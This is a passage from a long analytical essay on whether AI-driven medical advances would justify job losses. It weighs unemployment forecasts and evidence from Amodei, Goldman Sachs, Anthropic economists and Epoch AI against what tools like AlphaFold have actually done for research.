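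Finishing paperwork faster, such as the trial reports mentioned in the Anthropic founders' letter, helps patients only if the next step starts sooner. Suppose each of the three trial phases ends with a report that takes three months to write, and no other work can happen in the meantime. Eliminating the writing time would save nine months of a development process that typically lasts 12 years. The real saving is probably smaller, because companies can plan the next trial while they write up the last one.

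### "Where are all the receipts?"

In *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, the journalist Piper (2026) asked why AI had produced so little medical progress when its defenders talk so much about science. She writes that AI executives think the potential benefits, especially in science and medicine, justify the risks. The remarks she quotes just before this predict lost jobs and concentrated wealth but don't mention cures, so the justification is her summary of their position.

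Piper says AI plainly makes coding and data analysis easier, and that people wouldn't use it for writing so much if they got nothing out of it. But she asks how powerful AI has to become before it starts to help science. An early paper by a doctoral student at MIT attracted wide attention by claiming that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool, but it turned out to be fraudulent. Piper also compares AI with Facebook, which was supposed to connect the world but seems to her to be quite bad for people.

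Part of the answer to her question is that drugs take so long to develop, whereas a programmer can run a piece of code and see within minutes whether it works. Rentosertib's target dates from 2019 and zasocitinib from 2020, well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so their results are almost no evidence of what the models of 2026 can do. Those models may be far better at finding drugs, but it will take years of trials to know.

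## How many jobs has AI displaced, and how many more are forecast?

Job losses should show up much sooner than cures, which must first go through clinical trials. Nobody has a reliable count of the jobs AI has displaced so far. Companies have blamed it for about 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, and young people are finding it harder to get into some kinds of office work, but the main studies have found no widespread job losses in the American economy. Forecasts are far larger. The investment bank Goldman Sachs thinks AI could displace up to 9% of workers, and one Anthropic researcher expects almost everyone to become unemployable.

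### Half of entry-level office jobs by May 2030

Amodei told Axios on 28 May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, meaning sometime between May 2026 and May 2030.

Others sometimes make the forecast sound bigger. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, omits "entry-level" and mentions only the 20%. Amodei himself has also used milder verbs. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, and he later spoke of their "being disrupted", which may mean that they survive in another form.

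The table turns the unemployment rates into people, assuming that the American labour force stays at about 170 million.

| Unemployment rate | People out of work | Increase since November 2026 | Monthly increase needed by May 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (November 2026) | 6.8 million | – | – |
| 10% | 17 million | 10.2 million | 243,000 |
| 20% | 34 million | 27.2 million | 648,000 |

An unemployment rate of 10% would match the peak after the 2008 financial crisis. Losing half of all entry-level office jobs could cause it if there were about 20 million such jobs, or one job in eight, and nobody who lost one found other work. The same loss would push unemployment to 20% only if entry-level office jobs made up a third of all employment, so the higher figure makes sense only if the losses spread well beyond junior staff.

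### From farms to offices

Amodei uses farming to explain how workers have recovered from earlier automation. Better ploughs made each farmer more productive. Seed drills and threshing machines then took over whole tasks, but farmers could earn more by doing more of the remaining work. Farm employment collapsed only once tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything, and the workers moved to factories and later to offices. The share of Americans living on farms fell from 90% about 250 years ago to the low single digits today, and nearly everyone still found work.

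Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, partly because of its speed. In two years, he says, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. Farming's share of jobs fell by about 3.5 percentage points a decade on average, and much of the change happened between generations, as farmers' children took other work. Under Amodei's forecast, unemployment would rise by 6 to 16 percentage points within five years. He accepts that speed makes the transition more painful without ruling out an eventual recovery.

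His argument about cognitive breadth is a more serious challenge to the farming story. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could normally try another, but AI may disrupt all three at once. It may also be good at whatever new jobs appear, whereas threshing machines couldn't do the factory jobs that farm workers moved into.

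Amodei also fears that AI will displace people according to ability. He has seen models go from mediocre to very strong at programming, and expects the same in other office work. People can learn a new trade much more easily than they can change their general intellectual ability, and he worries about an "underclass" with no work or very low pay. There is little evidence for this so far. The best studies find a divide by age and experience, and people can gain experience if someone hires them.

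Machines usually leave some tasks for people, but Amodei doubts that AI will do so for long. If a machine makes widgets but a worker still has to load the raw material, which takes 1% of the old effort, that worker can help make 100 times as many widgets. AI developers, however, look for the tasks their models fail at and train the next model on them. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this flaw was permanent until developers fixed it.

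He answers several objections in the same essay. He argues that slow adoption by big companies would only delay job losses, since start-ups could help those companies adopt AI or replace them. He adds that robots may also take over the physical work that displaced workers move into, and that some customers already prefer a machine to a person because it is more patient.

Another objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on a case. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive than a person, the trouble of dealing with the person could outweigh the value of the work. Even where the principle holds, it guarantees only that people have something to sell, and their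 wages might be too low to live on.

### What the employment figures show

American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. But even if all million had stayed in the labour force and failed to find jobs, the rate would be only about 4.6%.

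Economists disagreed about the health of this labour market. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the country was at or near full employment and had few idle people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw a "low hire, low fire" economy, which is comfortable for people with jobs but hard on those looking for their first.

Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs runs from May 2023 to October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. American employers typically lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month for all reasons. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that the count covers only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's broader estimate, as of June, was a net loss of 11,000 jobs a month to AI in affected industries. Unemployment would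 have to grow 22 times as fast as that to reach even 10% by May 2030.

Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction. Subtracting the layoffs from this estimate doesn't give the net number of jobs AI has created, because the layoff figure is a partial count and the construction figure measures growth above a trend. The building work also ends when the data centre is finished, and the jobs go to different people, since a copywriter laid off in New York can't easily become an electrician in Louisiana.

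Call centres offer a clearer case, because chatbots already answer customers. Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* that Altman said customer support jobs would be "totally gone". Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell from a year earlier in only the latest eight of the firm's 70 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009.

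Revelio Labs also found that only about 11% of call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs move into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay rises by 7–13%. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

Sellers reported that outsourcing in the Philippines was still growing in August 2026. AI may be helping to move the work as well as eliminate it. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when software helps people work across languages. An American agent could therefore lose a job to a Filipino agent partly because of AI.

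### Fewer first jobs

The best current evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

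A 19% shortfall doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs have vanished, because a graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment in programming and raises it in nursing. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2% below its 2022 level, while employment in every older age group had risen.

Employers created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, and dismissed few of those they already employed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that AI is good at knowledge that can be taught from a textbook, which is much of what a new graduate offers. Experienced staff also know things they learned on the job. If they are right, companies that hire fewer juniors now may run short of experienced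 staff later.

Older workers seem less likely to lose their jobs, but those aged 35 and over suffer most when they do, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026).

Labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards thinks general weakness in the labour market could explain almost everything happening to young workers. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she notes that hiring began to slow soon after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in 2022. When many people apply for each job, employers can demand three years of experience for work that used to require none.

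Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested part of this explanation. The gap remained when they controlled for exposure to interest rates and remote work, and when they excluded technology firms. It kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and part of it opened before ChatGPT's release. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the payroll data. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

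Other researchers have found little disruption in the overall figures. A team from the Budget Lab at Yale, writing for Brookings, found no increase in AI exposure among the unemployed. This is compatible with the Stanford result because unemployment figures classify people by their last job, and graduates who have never had a job have no occupation in the data.

### What is AI-washing?

In layoffs, AI-washing means blaming AI for job cuts made largely for other reasons. A company may have overhired during the pandemic or want to cut costs in case of a recession. Edwards says companies then put AI in the press release because investors reward it. A company can have several motives at once, and she adds that "honestly the company itself might not know" which one mattered.

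Monthly counts of AI layoffs support her suspicion. Lichtenberg reports figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, showing that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. A few large announcements can distort any single month, but AI's usefulness did not fall that sharply over the summer, so the reasons companies give clearly depend on more than what the software can do.

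Goldman's count can also be too low. If a company fills only half its vacancies because its staff now use chatbots, it makes no announcement, and the count will miss those jobs. People can also lose their jobs because of AI even when it does none of their work. Andy Challenger, of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, argues that companies are spending the money that used to pay for some roles on chips and data centres, whether or not AI replaces those roles.

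Researchers can compare occupations instead of relying on press releases. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in May that employment had fallen by 0.2% in 18 occupations exposed to AI and risen by 0.8% elsewhere. Edwards called this "illustrative, but not definitive", because exposed industries may also depend more on investors and cheap borrowing. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't raises a similar problem, because a thriving company may adopt AI and hire more people for separate reasons.

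### Waiting for a recession

Goldman's forecast is large but much less drastic than Amodei's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that the bank's economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to eventually raise productivity by 15% and displace up to 9% of workers along the way. He expects slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3%. In August 2025, he and a colleague estimated displacement at 6–7%, assuming the same productivity gain. In June 2026, he described the 9% as about 15 million people over a decade.

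Displacing 15 million people would not necessarily cause mass unemployment. Edwards says the average spell out of work lasts less than three months. If 1.5 million people lost their jobs each year and each took three months to find another, about 375,000 of them would be out of work at any time, adding 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

But the losses may not be spread evenly over time. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed steady while the economy grew and dropped sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. If a recession concentrated all 15 million losses in two years and each displaced worker needed a year to find work, AI alone would raise the unemployment rate by more than four percentage points.

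Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. It also reflects early adoption, since only a quarter of American workplaces were using AI by Goldman's latest count. These figures leave defenders of the trade-off argument with little harm to justify so far, though young workers already have a reasonable complaint.

### Disagreement inside Anthropic

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on 18 months of the company's research and concluded that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude had not fared worse in the unemployment figures than other workers. In March, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor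 market impacts of AI*, had proposed a measure for this kind of comparison called "observed exposure", which combines what language models could do in theory with what people use them for.

McCrory did find weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year, but said that forecast could change if AI became able to automate innovation itself.

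McCrory's findings are consistent with what Amodei wrote in January, that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. The two disagree more about the technology. McCrory calls AI "stubbornly jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and he found no occupation in the government's database in which Claude handles every task. Amodei expects developers to fix such weaknesses within months. If McCrory is right, people will keep finding work doing the tasks AI does poorly. But a list of what Claude can't do in July 2026 is of little use for predicting employment in 2030 if the weaknesses disappear as quickly as Amodei expects.

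Amodei's emphasis has moved back and forth. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, he argued in May 2026 that the unautomated 10% of a job could expand to fill a worker's day, and he cited Amdahl's law. This computing rule states that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed, so a person who does the last tenth of a job becomes the bottleneck and remains valuable. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for government support. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), published that June, states that the company is "not seeking job displacement".

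Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, told Platformer that software engineering as people know it is ending, but that a new profession of "builders" would create more jobs than AI destroys. James Manyika of Google argued in the same series that automating a task is much easier than automating a whole job.

Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, made the most extreme prediction in November. He expects people to lose their current jobs, move briefly to new occupations and then become unable to find any work. He called it "very likely that pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”* that Lin expects this within "mere months", but none of the remarks Wilkins quotes gives a date. Lin did say that AI would "very soon" be more capable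 than the person listening.

### Are the forecasts marketing?

Wilkins notes that Lin's interview appeared days before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and that Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares. Investors may value a company more highly if they think its product could replace every worker. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson had written more generally in April that "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch." Customers may also buy AI because they are afraid of falling behind.

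This explanation is of limited use because critics can apply it to almost anything the company says. When Amodei sounded calmer in May, Lichtenberg suggested that frightening forecasts might have become a political liability. If alarm and reassurance both count as signs of self-interest, neither helps much in judging the forecast. McCrory, who also works for Anthropic, published evidence that its technology had not yet raised unemployment, which is unlikely to frighten customers into buying it.

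Amodei told Axios that critics who accuse AI companies of "just hyping it up" should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" The question is a fair reason to prepare, though it isn't evidence for his forecast. Edwards considers the idea of a permanent class of unemployable people close to absurd, but she too wants better support for the unemployed before any wave of layoffs, because millions of Americans are already out of work.

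## Do medical breakthroughs depend on automating ordinary jobs?

Cures are a reason to accept layoffs only if a society can't get the cures without the layoffs. People who defend the trade rarely explain why this would be so, but there are three plausible reasons. First, a general AI system that can do a biologist's work may also be able to do a bookkeeper's. Second, selling AI to the bookkeeper's employer may fund the biological research. Third, the research may need so many new laboratories, machines and computers that only a heavily automated economy could supply them.

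### One model for the biologist and the bookkeeper

Programming is the clearest example of a shared ability. A model that writes software to analyse tumour scans can also write software for a bank, so its developer can hardly improve one skill without improving the other. The same is probably true of reading long documents and planning projects.

An AI model that can do both medical research and ordinary jobs makes layoffs possible, but employers still decide whether to make them. A developer could sell its best model only to laboratories and hospitals, much as pharmacies can supply morphine and supermarkets can't. One company would struggle to do this alone, because a rival that sold to everyone would take its customers. Nothing in biology rules out such a restriction, but it would probably need a law, which might be hard to pass.

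*Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) points out that executives also have different systems in mind when they promise cures. Hassabis means tools like AlphaFold that speed up protein prediction and drug discovery. Amodei, in her reading, relies on recursive self-improvement, in which each model trains a better one until some model can solve everything. His 2024 essay simply assumes that powerful AI exists. Brockman told a story about a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine. According to Demsas, ChatGPT helped the owner find the right people, machines and techniques, but it did not make the vaccine or cure the dog.

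Of these, only the system Demsas attributes to Amodei could obviously replace office workers on a large scale. The dog's owner used a general model, but it led him to specialists rather than replacing them.

### Who pays for the biology?

Training the most capable general models costs far more than most laboratories could afford, so other customers have to pay much of the cost. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by Willison (2025), thinks AI companies promise investors that employers will replace workers with AI, keep half of the workers' salaries and give the other half to the AI company.

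Doctorow was mocking the sales pitch, but his version gives a way to estimate how much research the layoffs could fund. Suppose each lost job paid $60,000 a year and the AI company received half, or $30,000. If the company spent all of that on cancer research, it would take 240,000 lost jobs to match the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion. If it spent 1%, it would take 24 million, almost the full rise in unemployment under Amodei's 20% forecast.

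Some money reaches medicine. Demsas's notes cite coverage of an investment in Alzheimer's research by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. But selling office software doesn't oblige a company to spend any particular share of the proceeds on medical research.

Falling prices are another difficulty. In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold every 12 months. If competition leads AI companies to pass those savings on to customers, the $30,000 fee becomes $3,000 a year later, and the employer keeps nearly all of the salary. The AI company would then need ten times as many sales to raise the same sum.

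The revenue also doesn't have to come from layoffs. A lawyer who pays for an AI assistant and keeps her job contributes as much to the AI company's research budget as a firm that pays the same fee and lays off a lawyer. Taxpayers can also fund research directly, as they did for much of the Human Genome Project. So the need for money is a fairly good argument for selling AI widely, but a weak one for accepting job losses.

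### Ten gigawatts for cancer or for schools

In his September 2025 blog post *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer or how to give every student on Earth a personal tutor (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025). If computing power were limited, he wrote, people would have to choose between the two. He argued for building more because "no one wants to make that choice."

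Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. In the same post, Altman said he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, though he expected it to take years to reach that pace. Once it did, a second 10 gigawatts would follow the first after ten weeks, so the choice would be whether the students or the patients waited those ten weeks. The shortage is more serious if the factory never reaches that pace.

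Scarce computing power can also be an argument against automating offices quickly. During a shortage, a chip used to answer an insurer's emails can't be used to search for cancer drugs, and a government that cared most about cures would give laboratories priority. Over a longer period, the insurer's fees might pay for more chips than it uses. Altman was counting on something like this, since he called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue". Office automation may therefore compete with medical research at first and help to finance it later.

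Altman qualified his 10-gigawatt figure with "maybe" and gave no calculation to support it. If the main obstacles are a shortage of good data and the time trials take, as Javorsky argues, another 10 gigawatts might do little for cancer patients.

### The Epoch AI argument

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, makes the most detailed case for a link between wide automation and medical progress. Erdil and Barnett thought that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had overestimated how much AI would change the economy through research. They weren't trying to justify job losses.

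Their argument begins with American labour productivity, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to research paid for by private firms. Other economists' estimates imply a similar amount for public research. The table shows roughly where the rest came from.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share |
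|---|---|---|
| More equipment, buildings and other capital per worker | About 0.95 | 50% |
| Private research | 0.2 | 10% |
| Public research | 0.2 | 10% |
| Everything else, including better management and learning on the job | About 0.55 | 30% |
| Total | 1.9 | 100% |

They conclude that anyone who wants to create the most economic value with AI should automate the work that employers now spend the most on. They estimate that 10% more labour throughout the economy would raise output by about 6%, while 10% more research would raise it by a little over 1%. Even if research drove all the growth in efficiency, the second figure would be only about 3%. Americans also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

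Erdil and Barnett then look at the 14 tasks that an American government database lists for medical scientists. They judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone, including writing papers, applying for grants and teaching. The other eight include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Of the five most important tasks, only one is in the abstract group: standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures.

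By the time AI could do all 14, they argue, it would already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs, so a big acceleration in medicine would come only after several waves of disruptive automation. Even then, AI would speed up science mostly by doing work outside research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on. MRI scanners, for example, need liquid helium to cool their magnets, and supplying it takes work that brain research doesn't do.

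The list of tasks is less persuasive than the totals make it seem. Erdil and Barnett described their labels as guesses, and they put "plan and direct studies" among the tasks that need more than abstract reasoning. Only three of the 14 tasks clearly require physical work. Even if their count is right, AI could still bring a useful gain. If every task took the same amount of time and AI did six of them instantly, a scientist could finish the remaining eight in 57% of the original time, which would raise output by 75%. The gain would be smaller if the laboratory equipment was already in constant use.

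The growth figures probably also understate the contribution of research. When a hospital buys a new scanner, statisticians count it as capital, but someone had to invent it first. If firms keep investing because technology improves, some of the growth in the top row of the table also comes from research.

### Workers first, patients later

If Erdil and Barnett are right, medical progress would speed up dramatically only in an economy where machines already did much of the ordinary work. That would give defenders of the trade-off argument the premise they were missing, because a country that protected every job would also delay the cures.

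But a defender of this argument has to accept that the job losses would come before the cures. Amodei's investors heard that four kinds of disease would be relics in less than a decade. Erdil and Barnett expect "several years or decades" of increasingly disruptive automation before AI surpasses people at nearly everything and growth takes off. They predict that public opinion will turn during that time, because people will have seen the layoffs but not yet the medical results. A worker who loses her job early on could reasonably ask whether those results will ever come.

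The jobs that AI replaces may also not be the ones whose automation would help medical research. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, and that these robots then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. That would help supply laboratories, but it would displace miners, drivers and factory workers. Amodei's forecast was about junior office staff, and replacing an insurance clerk would help build a helium plant only if the insurer's savings ended up paying for it.

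Erdil and Barnett expect AI developers to earn more from software that does ordinary office tasks than from "Nobel Laureate"-level models for biology, since most of the value of a discovery goes to people other than the company that made it. This is a reason to think office software will bring in the money developers need, but it also gives a profit-seeking company a reason to spend that money on more office software.

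Erdil has a professional stake in broad automation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as a founder of Mechanize, "a company dedicated to automating all work", and by November 2026 he was a researcher at Google DeepMind. Still, arguing that the cures come first would have been more convenient for a company like Mechanize.

### Did 2026 follow this order?

AI transformed mathematics without first automating ordinary jobs. In November 2026, when American unemployment was 4.0%, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

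Erdil and Barnett can reply that mathematics is almost entirely abstract reasoning, which they had called the easiest part of research to automate. Their account fits biology better. When OpenAI showed in December 2025 that GPT-5 could contribute to new laboratory work, Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) noted that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics, because progress in biology depends on real experiments.

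Piper offered a different explanation in her debate with Demsas. She argued that language models are good at tasks where someone can verify the answer, and that curing cancer is full of tasks where nobody can. A proof checker can check whether a model's proof works, but nothing comparable can check whether a new drug will keep patients alive longer. On this view, language models do better at work that is easy to check, and both offices and laboratories contain plenty of work that is easy to check and plenty that isn't.

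Office work has not been automated first in the way the essay predicted. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he also thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how productive they are. At the end of 2026, there had been neither mass job displacement nor a dramatic acceleration in medicine, and it was still unclear which would come first.

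Self-improving AI might become a superhuman researcher without first being used for years in ordinary offices, if it could keep finding better ways to train and run models on the same stock of chips. Erdil and Barnett thought this unlikely, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need more chips. They pointed to American factories, where machines and workers can only partly replace each other. If ideas and experiments were no easier to substitute for each other, self-improvement would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admitted that nobody had a good estimate of how easily one could replace the other in AI research.

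Erdil still held much the same view in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He put the chance of such a runaway process at 10–20% over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. But he expected AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, which would be a start on the physical work his essay treated as the main obstacle.

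### What is a cure worth?

Several readers of the Epoch AI essay objected that it measures the wrong thing. A cure is worth much more to people than it adds to economic output. If a drug saves a retired woman of 80 from leukaemia, it is valuable to her and her family, but productivity per hour of work doesn't change. The 0.4 points in the growth figures are therefore a poor measure of how much good medical research has done.

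Barnett replied that his claim was only about economic output, and that technological progress needs much more than formal research, including tools, infrastructure and the labour of people who put inventions to use. This is a fair answer, but it means that the figures on growth and wages only show where the economic gains are. They can't show that a society that wants cures should automate offices first. The evidence about medicine has to come from the tasks that medical researchers do and the equipment they use.

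Other critics thought that research would be among the first computer-based jobs to be automated. The first AI systems able to replace a skilled worker may be expensive to run, so companies would use them where salaries are highest, and top AI researchers earn a great deal. In research, having the best idea also matters more than making the fewest mistakes. A model that is brilliant one time in 20 could be valuable in a laboratory, where people can discard the other 19 ideas, but not in an operating theatre. These arguments are strongest for AI research. In biology, finding the brilliant idea among the 20 may take months of laboratory work.

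Past experience may also be a poor guide to how much AI could speed up research, because human limits slow research down. It takes nearly 30 years to raise and train a scientist, who can then do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. Better software and equipment never removed those limits, but AI might. Erdil and Barnett cited the modest effect of earlier programming tools as evidence that partial automation does little for science, but those tools were far weaker than the ones programmers use in 2026.

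### The case for specialised tools

The opposing view is that biologists can get much of the benefit from tools that don't threaten anyone else's job. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky works, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) that the danger lies in combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold is highly capable at its task but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre would give medical researchers many more tools of this kind and not build the general systems that could replace them.

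The evidence so far suggests that medical breakthroughs don't depend on automating ordinary jobs. The advances closest to patients, including the drugs zasocitinib and rentosertib and the Swedish breast-screening software, came mostly from specialised AI tools, and none of them required an insurer to automate its claims department. However, most of these projects began before general models were good enough to help, so they don't show that general models can't produce similar advances.

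AlphaFold is the best test, because economists can see what changed after its release. Solving one protein structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins whose structures scientists had already solved with proteins that had no known structure until AlphaFold predicted one. Only about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in their main database had already been solved, and the predictions added little for those.

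Basic research on the newly visible proteins grew by 16–25% relative to the others, and the gap had passed 35% by 2024, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that published the study. Scientists kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, using AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. By the end of the period, more than half of the new structures with no close relative already solved by experiment relied on those predictions. Although AlphaFold could do a central task of the entire profession, it had apparently become an aid to its members. Hill and Stein caution that tenured scientists may prefer to continue the work they trained for, and that better models may replace the experiments later.

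The study is less encouraging about drugs. Hill and Stein found that early drug experiments on proteins with newly revealed shapes did not increase in the three years after the release. Their data are noisy and leave out much of what companies do in private, but the likely explanation is that biologists can't tell from a protein's shape alone whether it matters in a disease. They have to establish that before a company will invest.

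Google DeepMind (2025) gives a more favourable account, citing an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab. Researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and work linked to the tool was twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article. The Innovation Growth Lab had support from Google DeepMind but kept full control of the analysis. Its own summary is less favourable, describing the effect on applied innovation as "moderate and mixed". The 40% may also partly reflect who chose to use AlphaFold, since another study cited by Hill and Stein found that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it.

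*Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, estimates the tool has made structural biology 5–10% more efficient. That is impressive for one free piece of software, but it would take many such tools, for many different problems, to bring most of the cures that Amodei has promised. Ricks of Eli Lilly has asked for such a range of tools.

### When general models do the specialists' work

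Aguirre's plan depends on specialised tools staying competitive, but general models have started to catch up. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 models could design proteins that bind to their targets. According to the announcement, as quoted by the Japanese news site らぼまる (2026), an internal research model also matched or outperformed specialised models on many protein-design tasks. If that becomes normal, laboratories that want the best tool will buy the same kind of general model that banks buy.

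That still wouldn't mean the bank has to use it to replace staff. The distinction between general and specialised systems is also becoming less clear, because a general model can run a specialised tool or write one when none exists. A hospital might prefer the tool on its own, because it is easier to test and can't send emails or move money.

Aguirre accepts that his approach, which does without general systems, would take longer to cure all diseases, and he writes that "this is a real cost". The delay gives the trade-off argument some support, though much less than its defenders usually claim. Suppose specialised tools would bring a cure for pancreatic cancer in 2045 and a fully automated economy would bring it in 2040. Defenders could then credit automation with the deaths prevented in those five years, but not with the benefits after 2045, which patients would get either way.

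### What evidence would settle it?

The two sides make different predictions, and researchers could check several of them.

| What to observe | If cures depend on wide automation | If specialised tools are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Success of new drugs in phase 2 while office employment stays steady | Little improvement | A clear rise |
| Early drug experiments on the proteins AlphaFold made visible | Flat until machines do most laboratory work | A rise as basic research accumulates |
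| General and specialised systems on the same disease, with equal budgets | General systems choose better targets | Specialised tools keep up |
| Countries that open AI to laboratories but restrict it in offices | Fewer new treatments than elsewhere | About as many |

The phase 2 results would be the most informative, because they depend on choosing the right target, but a molecule found in 2027 may not finish that phase until the 2030s. The comparison between countries would take even longer. It would also be hard to interpret, because new drugs cross borders and a cautious country could benefit from discoveries that a more automated one had funded.

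AI developers could answer the question about money much sooner by publishing how much of their revenue comes from customers who are cutting staff, and how much of it they spend on medical research.

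## Would the health gains outweigh the harm from lost jobs?

A cure for cancer could save more years of life than a very large wave of layoffs would take, if the layoffs really brought the cure forward by a few years. That condition is the weak point of the argument. Most people who have weighed AI's medical benefits against its harms have considered the risk that AI kills everyone, not unemployment.

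### "A form of murder"

The cost-of-delay argument counts the deaths and illness that a benefit would have prevented had it arrived sooner. Marc Andreessen made the bluntest version of it in his October 2023 manifesto. He wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). He also wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he called the resulting deaths "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

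Another writer at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. Andreessen's word "murder" is also hard to defend. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure hasn't killed anybody. His supporters could answer that halting research by law is more like stopping a surgeon at gunpoint. But the argument doesn't depend on calling delay murder, because a sensible government would want to know how many patients would die during a delay before it passed a rule that delayed research.

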